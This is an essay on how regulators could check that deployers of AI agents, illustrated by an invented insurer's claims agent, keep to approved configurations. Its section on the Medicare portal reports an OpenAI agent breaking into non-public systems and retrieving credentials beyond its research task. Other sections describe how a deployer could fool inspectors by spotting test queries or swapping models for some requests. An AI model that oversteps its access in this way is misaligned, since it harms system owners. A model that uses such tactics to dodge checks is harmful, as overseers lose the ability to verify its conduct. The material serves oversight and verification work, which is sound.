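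An auditor also makes four unannounced checks a year at random times, including nights and weekends. Four visits have only about a 5% chance of catching the two-hour weekly deviation, so they are poorly suited to finding brief breaches. They are mainly useful for checking the insurer's own tests. The auditor can trace a real claim to the machine that handles it, repeat the attempts at forbidden actions there, and see whether the insurer's scripts have been testing that machine or another copy of the system.

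For most missed tests, the insurer gets much less time than a nuclear operator would, because handlers can take over the claims. If the insurer misses the deadline in the last column, the agent may only draft payments until it passes the test. The insurer also has to examine the continuous record for the period the missed test should have covered. If the recorder was also down, there is no evidence for that period, and the regulator should treat the gap as a breach.

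### The periodic report and the signed declaration

Every quarter, the insurer sends the regulator a report. Most of its contents can come directly from the log, as in this invented example:

| Item | Entry for April to June |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Matched the approved one except for 40 minutes on 4 May, when an engineer added a web-search tool |
| Changes | Two rewordings of instructions; behavioural tests repeated after each |
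| Tests | 2,500 due; 2,493 on time; 7 late; 2 failed |
| Failures and responses | Tools on 4 May: tool removed, 11 claims reviewed. Quality of review in June: second reviewer added |
| Planted requests refused | 18, 17 and 15 out of 20 |
| Sampled claims | 299 read; no faults |
| Comparison with the provider's bill | 900 of 1,240,000 calls unmatched (0.07%), all apparently timeouts |
| Log | Root and number of entries on 30 June |

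The regulator can check several of these entries against other records. It already holds the log's hourly roots, and it can ask the provider for the number of calls. It could not check a statement such as "The insurer maintained effective oversight throughout the quarter."

A senior manager with the power to stop the agent then signs a declaration. It should state that the report lists every breach the insurer knows of, that the tests covered every copy of the agent, and that nobody prepared the agent for the tests. The engineers who ran the tests should sign for their own parts, because if only the manager signed, the manager could truthfully claim to have known nothing and the engineers would have made no declaration.

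Penalties for false statements to regulators already exist. In the United States, someone who knowingly makes a false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The penalty for a false declaration has to be much higher than the penalty for an honestly reported breach. Suppose both were €100,000 and the regulator discovered one concealed breach in ten. Concealing a breach would then cost the insurer €10,000 on average, while reporting it would cost €100,000. To remove that advantage, the regulator would have to fine concealed breaches at least €1 million or reduce the fine for firms that report their own. The NRC reduced the penalty in the case of the falsified rounds. A careless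 mistake in a report should carry a smaller penalty than a deliberate lie, but there should still be one, because otherwise managers would have a reason not to look closely at what they sign.

### Reporting events as they happen

Some events need to be reported before the end of the quarter. American nuclear operators report such events under section 50.73 of Title 10 of the federal regulations. In the EU, *Article 73* of the AI Act sets the rules for reporting serious incidents.

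| | Nuclear event report | Serious-incident report under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The plant's operator | The provider of a high-risk system, or in some cases the deployer |
| What triggers it | Among other events, running the plant in a way its technical specifications prohibit | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights |
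| Deadline | 60 days from discovery | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Early notice | By telephone within 1, 4 or 8 hours for urgent events | An incomplete first report |
| Follow-up | Cause, safety consequences, corrective action and similar earlier events | Investigation, risk assessment and corrective action |

The AI Act's deadlines are shorter, but they apply only after a serious incident. A nuclear operator must report running the plant outside its limits even if nobody was harmed. That trigger is much more useful for configuration limits. If the insurer's payment service had ignored the threshold for a month and every payment had happened to be correct, Article 73 would require no report, yet the regulator would want to know that the control had failed. The nuclear rule also sensibly exempts a late test if the equipment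 then passes it.

Article 73 probably would not apply to the insurer's agent, because it covers only high-risk systems. Where it does apply, the duty to report passes to the deployer if the provider does not respond within 24 hours, under the Commission's draft guidance as described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The Act's coverage of AI agents that break into other systems is also uncertain. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

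Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would suit any deployer. The insurer has to remove a forbidden tool at once, so it should save a copy of the configuration and the log first.

A regulator could combine the two systems for the insurer. The insurer would report a breach within 24 hours if it was ongoing, had affected a customer or had involved the loss of log entries, and would give a full account within 15 days. It could leave brief breaches without consequences, such as the 40-minute breach on 4 May, for the quarterly report.

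### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating the agent's experimental model, and had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model had trouble finding the figures and discovered a way into the non-public part of the portal. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files, but did not access individual patient records, according to the OpenAI statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

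Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events after the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, at least 29 days later.

Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, but a deadline that runs from awareness could have shortened the next 29. Neither Article 73 nor the nuclear rule covered this breach, but their time limits show how much the choice of limit matters. A 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's e-mail, and a two-day limit would have required one by 14 August. Under a 60-day limit, OpenAI would have had until 11 October, a month after its e-mail.

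During those 29 days, Services Australia, the portal's owner, did not know about a flaw that let outsiders run commands without an account or password. OpenAI could take its time to investigate while Services Australia bore the risk that somebody else would find it. With a deadline, a company that knows about a danger can't decide alone how long to wait before telling others.

OpenAI said in the e-mail that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but later said that the model had retrieved some. This is a good reason to require a quick first report and a corrected one later. If OpenAI had waited until it was certain of every detail, the agency would have lost still more time.

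A deadline also does little good if nobody reads the report. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff opened the e-mail almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute. A reporting rule should therefore name a recipient who is always on duty. Article 73 also gives the authorities seven days from notification to take appropriate measures.

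In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. In November, the Australian government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Accepting it does not yet create a duty to report, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

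### Whether reporting becomes paperwork

Critics of compliance reporting rightly point out that firms learn what a satisfactory report looks like and produce one every quarter, whatever is happening in their systems. Staff may also record checks they never made, as at Seabrook. A regulator who receives hundreds of nearly identical reports may treat them as the insurer's handlers treat their 300th approval request of the day.

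If software fills in the report from the log, reporting takes the insurer little effort and staff have fewer opportunities to invent results. But it also becomes easier to send a report that nobody at the company has read. The regulator can counter this by occasionally asking the manager who signed the declaration to explain an entry, such as why handlers refused only 15 planted requests in June, after 18 in April.

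Reports also help people other than the firm that files them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting partly as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. If three insurers report that the same supplier's tool has changed without notice, the regulator can warn other insurers. The Hugging Face incident prompted OpenAI to review its earlier training and evaluation runs, which is how it found the Medicare breach. Similarly, the NRC's notice about Seabrook led other operators to compare their own door records.

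These benefits come mainly from event reports, which weakens the case for long quarterly reports. If a regulator cannot say how a change in a given entry would affect what it does, it should drop the entry and spend the time on another unannounced check.

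## What a regulator can verify without access to the deployer's systems

An unannounced visit works only if the auditor can get into the insurer's systems. The insurer might refuse access or run its agent on rented computers in a country where the regulator has no authority. The regulator can still gather evidence from outside by filing test claims, asking the model provider for its records, holding cryptographic fingerprints of the insurer's log, checking remote attestations, and listening to customers and staff.

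These sources are much better at refuting compliance than at confirming it, because most configuration limits forbid something at all times and on every machine. A single unapproved payment of €2,500 refutes the insurer's statement that it keeps to its approval limit. Even after seeing a hundred properly approved payments, a regulator cannot confirm the statement, because the insurer may have handled others differently. A source can confirm compliance with a limit only if it covers all the relevant activity or shows that a breach was impossible.

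The table applies this to the insurer's seven limits. "Confirm" refers only to activity the source covers, so a second copy of the agent elsewhere could still be in breach.

| Limit | Test claims | Provider's records | Remote attestation | Customers and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Refute only | Confirm | Confirm, if the provider attests its model | Refute only |
| Tools | Refute only | Confirm, if the provider keeps the requests | Confirm the definitions | Refute only |
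| Code execution | Neither | Refute only | Confirm | Refute only |
| Network access | Refute only | Refute only | Confirm | Refute only |
| Human approval | Refute only | Neither | Confirm the agent's rule, not the payment service's | Refute only |
| Tool calls | Neither | Confirm, if the provider keeps the requests | Confirm | Refute only |
| Quality of review | Refute only | Neither | Neither | Refute only |

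Deposited log fingerprints have no column because they reveal nothing about any limit until the insurer hands over part of its log.

The regulator would take out policies under assumed names so that it could file test claims. It could put a link to its own web server in a claim. A visit from the insurer's network a few seconds later would suggest that the agent can reach a forbidden host, although a handler or an e-mail scanner might also have opened the link. The regulator could file a claim for €2,500 at three in the morning and see whether the money arrives before anyone could have read the request. It could also file large claims with obvious faults and see how many the handlers approve. But it could not tell from any reply to a customer how many tool calls the agent made.

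### Telling from the replies which model is running

A language model usually gives a different reply each time, because the software picks each word partly at random. A tester therefore has to compare whole collections of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to the service under test, and collect about ten replies to each prompt from both. They measure how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the two collections is then:

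D = s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2 × s(P, Q)

Here P is the trusted copy, Q is the service, and s is the average similarity of two replies to the same prompt. If both run the same model, replies from different sources are as similar as replies from the same source, and D is close to zero. If replies from the same source match at 20% of positions and replies from different sources match at 15%, D is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.10.

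Some distance will arise by chance. To allow for this, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate D, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original D is larger than 95% of the recalculated values, the tester concludes that the two sources differ. An honest service will still fail this test 5% of the time, so a regulator should repeat it before accusing anyone.

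Gao and colleagues tried the method on altered versions of five open-weight models. Some were quantised, meaning their weights were stored less precisely to save money, and others added a hidden watermark to their text. With 25 prompts and about 250 replies from each source, the method had a median detection rate of 77.4%. In a harder version that compared single characters, it detected every swap of one model for another, except between closely related Llama models, where it detected about three-quarters.

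Researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Replies from eleven of the services differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as a different model's would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference does not prove cheating, since a wrong setting can also cause one. However, only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the replies.

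A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. At a detection rate of 77.4%, about 23% of altered models would pass. An equivalence test assumes that the two sources differ by at least a chosen margin and finds them equivalent only if there is enough evidence against that assumption. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests for the same family of distance measures. A regulator that wants to confirm a model version should use this kind of test, which needs more replies when the margin is small.

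A deployer can also make a substitution harder to detect by switching models for only some requests. If the service uses a different model for a share f of its requests, the distance falls from D to f² × D. Using a cheaper model for 10% of requests therefore leaves 1% of the original distance, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many replies to detect the substitution.

### Why a deployer is harder to test than a provider

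These tests compare bare models, but a deployer adds instructions to its model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how the tests perform when a service runs the right model with added instructions. The test by Gao and colleagues wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases, and a second test based on text did so in 53%.

AgentProv looks at the model's choice of tools instead. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar tools with different names, and records which one the model picks. Each model's choices are stable, and added instructions seldom change them, so the false alarm rate was only 7%. With 20 such choices, each repeated 50 times, the method distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models. It also distinguished all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models.

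The regulator couldn't use this method on the insurer's agent from outside, because the tester has to supply the tools, and the agent's five tools all do different jobs. The method is better suited to testing companies that resell access to models. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.8% of 24 resellers' endpoints failed an identity check. Among the swaps it documented was a service sold as GPT-5 that ran GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. An insurer that bought from such a reseller would unknowingly breach its model limit, and the version name in each reply would not reveal the swap. The insurer should run the test itself before signing a contract.

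The regulator could build its own trusted copy of the agent. It already has the approved instructions and tool definitions on file, so it could run them with the approved model and an invented claims database, then compare the resulting e-mails with those the insurer sends. Both sets of e-mails would then come from the same instructions, which removes the main cause of false alarms. But the test needs about 250 replies, including ten to each prompt, and an insurer would notice ten identical reports of a burst pipe. The test is much more practical for a public chatbot, which anyone can ask the same question many times.

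### Checking a reply by recomputing it

If the regulator has the exact input to a model and the model's reply, it can run the approved model on the same input and see whether it gets the same reply. In practice, the replies can differ even if the deployer used the approved model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and with how busy the machine is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which running one prompt 1,000 times, with the random choice of words switched off, produced 80 different replies.

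Their method tolerates small rounding differences but leaves a cheat little room. The provider and the verifier use the same seed, a number that determines all the random choices. For each token in the reply, the verifier then calculates:

δ = max(ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T × gₜ)

In this formula, ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the random number the seed produces for that token, T is the temperature (a setting for how random the replies are), and t is the token the provider delivered. If the verifier would have chosen the same token, δ is zero, which happened for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. Rounding errors occasionally produce a small δ, while a different model produces larger values more often.

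By averaging across 300 tokens, roughly a page of text, Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly distinguish the approved model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. For one model running on mixed hardware, the basic method could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Checking a reply takes less computation than generating it, because the verifier can process the whole reply at once instead of producing it token by token.

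Without the shared seed, a verifier can still check whether the reply is about as probable as the approved model's replies usually are. But this check did little better than guessing when the researchers adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its average matched the approved model's. The check with a shared seed still caught the substitution.

*EigenAI* (2026) instead describes a system that removes the rounding differences. Its results are identical to the last bit, so anyone who disputes a reply can rerun it and look for an exact match. This makes the comparison simple but requires tight control over hardware and software, whereas the statistical method can work with several set-ups.

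Both the verifier and the provider need the model's weights. If the insurer buys access to a closed model, only the provider can recompute its replies. If the insurer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the regulator can download the same weights and do the following without visiting:

1. The insurer logs the full input, reply and seed for every call to the model, and deposits the log's fingerprint every hour.
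2. Months later, the regulator picks 100 claims from complaints or from the bank's list of transfers.
3. The insurer sends the log entries for those claims, with proofs that they match the deposited fingerprints.
4. The regulator recomputes the replies and compares them with the e-mails that customers received and the payments that the bank made.

If the insurer had used a cheaper model and logged that model's replies, the recomputation would expose the substitution. If it had logged the approved model's replies but acted on the cheaper model's, the log would not match the e-mails and payments. To pass, it would have to run the approved model on every claim and act on the result, which is what the limit requires. The check would not reveal an extra tool that the agent never used on those 100 claims.

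### What the provider's records can add

Comparing the insurer's log with the provider's bill can reveal missing calls. The provider may also hold the requests, including their instructions and tool definitions, but often not for long. According to Ansari's review of documentation from May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could choose to have nothing retained. Google kept comparable records for 90 days, or 60 for some advanced models. A regulator that asked OpenAI for records at the end of a 91-day quarter would get about a third of the quarter's records. Google can also log full requests and replies, but the customer has to switch this on and owns the table that stores them.

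The insurer could therefore remove this source of evidence just by changing a privacy setting, perhaps for good reasons. The regulator should make retention a condition of approval, at least until it has received the quarterly report and chosen its sample.

Token counts can reveal changes even if nobody keeps the text. All four providers in Ansari's review report how many tokens of each request came from a cache, a temporary store that avoids processing the same text again. An agent's instructions and tool definitions open every request, so the insurer would normally cache that part. Suppose the approved text is 3,200 tokens long. If the cached count rises to 3,450 on Monday morning and falls back that afternoon, somebody has probably added about 250 tokens, which could well be a new tool. The regulator would learn this without reading any customer's claim. An unchanged count would not confirm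 compliance, though, because somebody could reword the text without changing its length.

Providers also verify their customers' identities, to varying degrees. The regulator could ask each large provider for a list of the accounts in the insurer's name. This would reveal a forgotten second account, but not a contractor's account or an open-weight model running on the insurer's own hardware.

### Customers and staff

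A customer has the insurer's e-mails, the dates and the payment, and can report that the insurer refused a claim without giving a reason or never answered an appeal. A single complaint doesn't show which limit the insurer broke, but the regulator can use 30 complaints about the same wrong policy clause to decide which claims to sample.

Customers could supply much stronger evidence if replies carried signatures. Under Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, a user could take a signed reply to a regulator to show that the model's safety test had missed a fault. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could also prove in court which model was driving during an accident.

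Staff can refute almost any claim in the table because they see things outsiders cannot. An engineer may know that a second copy of the agent processes claims at night, and a claims handler may know that colleagues approve requests without reading them. The regulator still needs to corroborate such reports, which is far easier when they name a machine, an account or a date. A lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance, since few people may know about a violation, and those who do may stay quiet out of loyalty or fear.

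Ansari discusses two models that would make reports easier to obtain. Medicines regulators run their own databases of side effects, so reports do not have to pass through the manufacturer. In aviation, legal scholarship emphasises keeping safety reports separate from questions of liability and having independent bodies investigate them. The AI Act takes some steps in this direction. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that the Act has been infringed complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report infringements. A handler who reported a breach of the regulator's own conditions might need protection under another law, because the Act probably does not impose those conditions on the insurer.

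### The deployer that recognises the inspector

A deployer that can tell an inspector's queries from ordinary ones can defeat any outside test by answering the inspector with the approved configuration and everyone else with another.

Suppose the insurer's agent mishandles 1% of claims. A regulator that files 299 test claims has a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault. If the insurer's software recognises 90% of the test claims and sends them to a compliant copy of the agent, the faults affect only 0.1% of the test claims, and the regulator's chance falls to 26%. The software may recognise test claims easily because the policies are all new, share a bank account or come from one internet address, or because the claims describe damage that no plumber ever repaired.

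Outsiders can check an open-weight model without a shared seed if they set the temperature to zero, because the model then always picks its highest-scoring token. But few ordinary customers use that setting, so Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could run the full model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for all others.

The regulator could disguise its test claims better by recruiting real policyholders, varying the wording and spreading the claims over a year, which would help a little. It would do better to sample ordinary claims after the insurer has handled them. The insurer can't treat the sampled claims differently if they haven't been chosen yet, and the deposited fingerprints stop it from rewriting the log afterwards. This is the main advantage of records over test queries, but it does not help with activity that left no record outside the insurer.

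Outside tests are also poor at identifying the cause of a fault. Marino and Lane note that an inspector who deliberately stays at arm's length may have too little information to find it. A statistical test may show that the replies do not come from the approved configuration, but not whether the insurer changed the model, the instructions or the temperature. The regulator then has to ask the insurer, and needs the legal power to demand an answer.

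### How governance mechanisms hold up against a dishonest deployer

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use against deployers with low, medium and state-level capability. The 60 ratings fall as follows:

| Deployer's capability | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| State-level | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Total | 11 | 20 | 29 |

All seven enforcement mechanisms, including access controls, sandboxes and rate limits, are adequate against a deployer of low capability. A deployer at the next level may be able to run a model outside the provider's control, and only remote attestation and cryptographic signatures on the model's reasoning and tool calls are adequate at that level. A state can also run models on its own hardware, and it may be able to steal or subvert the keys behind the signatures. Only attestation, signatures and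 rate limits have partial ratings against a state. Rate limits have one because a deployer may still need a commercial platform to operate at large scale.

An evasive insurer with competent engineers probably belongs in the middle row, so most of the controls that work well on careless firms would give a regulator only partial protection, or none, against that insurer.

Ansari chose the harsher rating when in doubt, which lowers the totals. But where providers offered different versions of a mechanism, Ansari generally assumed the strongest version a regulator could demand. Ansari also treated some mechanisms that are not yet on sale, including attestation of a provider's models, as if they soon would be. Both choices raise the totals.

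Nobody else has rescored any of the 60 ratings. If other people disagreed with them as often as the second rater disagreed with Ansari's readiness ratings, about 17 would change.

Two results also look odd, because a mechanism should not work better against a more capable deployer. Attestation rises from "partial" against a low-capability deployer to "adequate" against a medium-capability one, and usage and token counting rises from "inadequate" to "partial". At least one rating in each pair is probably wrong. Lowering attestation's rating in the middle row would leave only one adequate mechanism above the lowest tier. The broad decline from the top row to the bottom is more believable than any single rating, because most of the mechanisms run on a platform that a capable deployer can leave.

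### Legal powers in place of access

A regulator that cannot inspect a system can still require others to hand over evidence and penalize those who refuse or lie. The AI Act contains several such powers, but they are poorly suited to the insurer's case.

Article 21 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give authorities, on reasoned request, the documents that demonstrate compliance and access to the automatic logs under the provider's control. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to cooperate with the authorities. The EU has postponed both obligations to December 2027 or later. Article 74 lets market surveillance authorities see a provider's documentation and its training and testing data, remotely if necessary. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the other ways of checking or found them insufficient.

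These articles would help the insurer's regulator only if the agent were high-risk, which it probably isn't. The regulator should therefore write equivalent duties into its approval. The insurer would have to produce any log entry within, say, five working days, and its contracts would have to let the model provider and the bank answer the regulator's questions directly. Without such a clause, a provider might refuse to answer, citing confidentiality.

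Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use stronger powers over the companies that develop general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

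These powers concern the provider's own compliance. The Commission could use them to find out whether a provider had assessed the risks of its model, but Article 91 does not obviously let it demand a provider's records to check what one customer did. An evaluation of the model would not reveal whether an insurer had connected it to a sixth tool.

Document requests also depend on an honest reply, since the insurer could leave out a second copy of the agent. But once it receives a request, the insurer can no longer hide a breach just by staying silent. It has to disclose the breach or make a false statement, which several employees may know to be false.

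### Lessons from agreements between states

States face a harder version of the problem, because they can't compel one another to produce documents. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how countries could check that others keep an agreement on AI. It distinguishes unilateral methods, such as satellite images and intelligence, from cooperative ones, in which the country being checked helps demonstrate its own compliance. Satellites can show that a country has built a data centre but not what the chips inside are computing, so Harack and colleagues consider unilateral methods of limited use for verifying compliance with rules about computation.

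One assessment is that countries cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. It rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work. Under one scheme, countries would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where software could analyse sensitive records without revealing them to either side. The same assessment is that verification of AI-enabled weapons will probably remain limited even after the five years.

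The insurer's regulator is in a better position because it can make cooperation a condition of letting the agent run, and a claims department has less to keep secret than an army does. The regulator could also use a jointly trusted machine. The insurer would send the log entries for 100 sampled claims to a computer that both sides had inspected. That computer would recompute the replies, compare the payments with the bank's list and report only the mismatches, so the regulator's staff would not have to read the claims themselves.

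Some checks require an inspector to be on site at the insurer, such as listing every program that can reach the payment service or watching a handler approve requests. A regulator with no right of entry should approve only configurations in which a hidden copy of the agent could do little harm.

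## Dividing the work among many deployers

The NRC budgets about 194 inspector hours a year for testing checks at a typical nuclear site. An AI regulator that gave 100,000 deployers the same attention would need about 12,000 inspectors, if each worked 1,600 hours a year:

100,000 × 194 = 19.4 million hours

19.4 million ÷ 1,600 ≈ 12,100 inspectors

The figure of 100,000 is an assumption, because most deployers do not have to register anywhere and any count would depend on whether it included small users such as dentists with booking chatbots. But inspecting even 10,000 deployers would take about 1,200 inspectors, and the 194 hours cover only one of the NRC's inspection procedures.

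Suppose the regulator has 200 inspectors, who work 320,000 hours a year between them. They could inspect about 1,650 deployers to the nuclear standard and reach each one every 60 years or so. Or they could spend 3.2 hours a year on everybody, which is barely enough to read four quarterly reports. Full inspection of every deployer is impossible, so the regulator has to choose what to leave out. It has five main ways to do so, which it can combine:

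| Approach | Who pays | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers by risk | Mostly deployers in the upper tiers | Breaches in the lowest tier, and deployers in the wrong tier |
| Checks that the provider makes once for all its customers | The provider, which passes the cost on in its prices | Whatever each customer sets up itself |
| Accredited private assessors | The deployer | Changes between visits, and faults that an assessor would rather not find in a paying client |
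| Automated evidence | The deployer, plus the regulator for software to read it | Conduct that the software does not measure, and false records |
| Random audits with heavy penalties | The regulator, which may recover some of the cost through fines | Most breaches in any given year |

### Sorting deployers by risk

The payment-card industry sorts shops mainly by how many card payments they take. The largest generally need a yearly visit from an outside assessor, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. A shop can't easily understate its number of payments, because its bank processes them.

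An AI regulator could similarly ask providers how many calls each customer makes, but the number of calls is a poor guide to risk. An agent that makes ten calls a day to a power grid's control system could do more harm than a chatbot that answers a million questions about opening hours. The tier should depend on what the agent can do, how many people a fault could affect, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

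The regulator might divide its 320,000 hours like this:

| Group | Example | Number | What the regulator does | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | Agent that helps run a power grid | 1,000 | Inspects each for 120 hours | 120,000 |
| Middle tier | The insurer's claims agent | 9,000 | Spends 10 hours on each, reading reports and rechecking assessors' work | 90,000 |
| Low tier | Text-only adviser | 90,000 | Audits a random 2% for 40 hours each | 72,000 |
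| Providers | Company that serves models to deployers | 10 | Inspects each for 2,000 hours | 20,000 |
| Complaints and urgent reports | Unexplained refusals of claims | Varies | Investigates | 18,000 |

The insurer belongs in the middle tier. Its agent handles customers' personal data and could in theory pay out €40 million a month without anyone's approval (20,000 claims at €2,000 each). But the insurer can correct most mistakes with a later payment, and handlers can take over if the agent has to stop.

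Deployers have a reason to place themselves in a lower tier. The EU's AI Act already lets providers decide that a system in one of its sensitive categories is not high-risk. They still have to register the system, but the 2026 amendments reduced the information they must supply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They must also document their reasoning, but nobody outside the company will check it unless the authorities ask to see it. Random audits of the low tier should therefore test whether each firm belongs there as well as whether it stays within its limits.

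### Private assessors in payment-card security

In this scheme, the insurer would pay an accredited auditor to make four unannounced checks a year on each middle-tier deployer. If each check took 16 hours, the 9,000 deployers in that tier would need 576,000 auditor hours a year, or about 360 full-time auditors. Private firms would then supply nearly twice as many people as the regulator employs.

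The payment-card industry has for years relied on private assessors to check companies against the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a set of rules for protecting card data. Verizon, which sells these assessments, found that 48.4% of the organisations it inspected maintained full compliance in 2015, 55.4% in 2016 and 52.5% in 2017, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. The share had fallen to 27.9% by Verizon's 2020 report, according to Security Magazine's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure*.

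In an earlier Verizon report, 80% of organisations also failed when assessors checked them between annual assessments, down from 92.5% in 2013. According to Digital Transactions, Verizon described a yearly pass as evidence only that the company could show compliance at that moment, for the sites and devices sampled. An annual visit to the insurer would have the same weakness.

These figures make compliance look somewhat worse than it was. A company that misses a single requirement does not count as fully compliant, even if its card data is reasonably safe. Verizon's clients are not a random sample, and Verizon has a commercial interest in showing that compliance is hard to maintain. But the figures come from companies that had an assessor, so we can infer little from them about the many small shops that only fill in a questionnaire.

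Compliance also varied by industry. In Verizon's 2018 report, 77.8% of IT services companies complied fully, compared with 56.3% of retailers and 38.5% of hospitality businesses, according to eWeek. AI regulators should probably expect a similar pattern, because many deployers, like hotels, will have few technical staff.

Verizon also found that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed breach of card data were meeting the requirement to track and monitor access when the breach happened. About half of the organisations in its ordinary assessments met every requirement, including that one. The gap suggests that companies without working logs are more likely to suffer a breach, although investigators may also look harder after a breach than assessors do on routine visits.

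None of this shows how often assessors pass a client that should have failed. Assessors have a reason to be lenient, because a client can take its business elsewhere. American truck-driving schools have a similar incentive, because their trainees pay them. In *Securing Our Roads* (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation promises more sting operations against schools that certify unqualified drivers. The department also reports that regulators removed more than 6,800 unqualified training providers from the federal register in a year.

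An AI regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the assessor and billing the deployer. It should also repeat some of each assessor's checks shortly afterwards. If an assessor reported no faults at 20 deployers and inspectors found serious ones at five of them, the regulator could withdraw the assessor's accreditation.

### Shared checks and automatic records in trucking

Federal rules limit how long American truck drivers may work, and since December 2017 nearly all semi-trucks have needed an electronic logging device to record those hours automatically. The supplier certifies that the device meets the federal standard, and every haulage company that buys one relies on that certification. The insurer would rely on its model provider in much the same way, for example to prove which model version is running.

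Device suppliers certified their own products. The trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), historically listed devices without testing them, inspecting their software or otherwise verifying suppliers' claims, according to a consultant quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking. The FMCSA has acknowledged that this process let suppliers register faulty devices and re-register revoked ones, as Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* reports.

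The FMCSA revoked 79 devices between January 2025 and 20 May 2026, according to CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026). In November 2026 it removed another 133 at once in a crackdown on fraud, reports Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Cracking down on fraud*. (FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) gives a lower count.)

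Some suppliers allegedly helped their customers cheat. In sworn statements, drivers at a company with 200 trucks described a service that edited their logs on demand to give them extra hours. Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* reports that two devices the FMCSA later revoked had the same address and owner as the one in those allegations. It adds that inspectors find such fabrication hard to detect. Overdrive's *ELD registry cleanup* reports that another revoked device came from a supplier whose earlier device had let a driver operate for 47 hours before a fatal crash.

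A failed shared check also costs the customers money. Haulage companies have 60 days to replace a revoked device, and after that inspectors can take their drivers off the road. If an AI regulator stopped accepting a provider's checks, thousands of deployers would face the same problem at once. The insurer could hand its claims to human handlers in the meantime, but a smaller firm might have nobody to take over.

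In December 2025 the FMCSA announced that it would vet devices before listing them. The new process does not include the independent certification that Canada requires, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA removes more than a dozen ELDs from registered list*. Lockridge (2026) reports in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* that the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, now wants independent certification too.

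An AI regulator should test shared checks itself, which is also the work that takes the least time per deployer. Inspecting ten providers for 2,000 hours each would take 20,000 hours, or 12 minutes per deployer if each of the 100,000 deployers used one of the ten.

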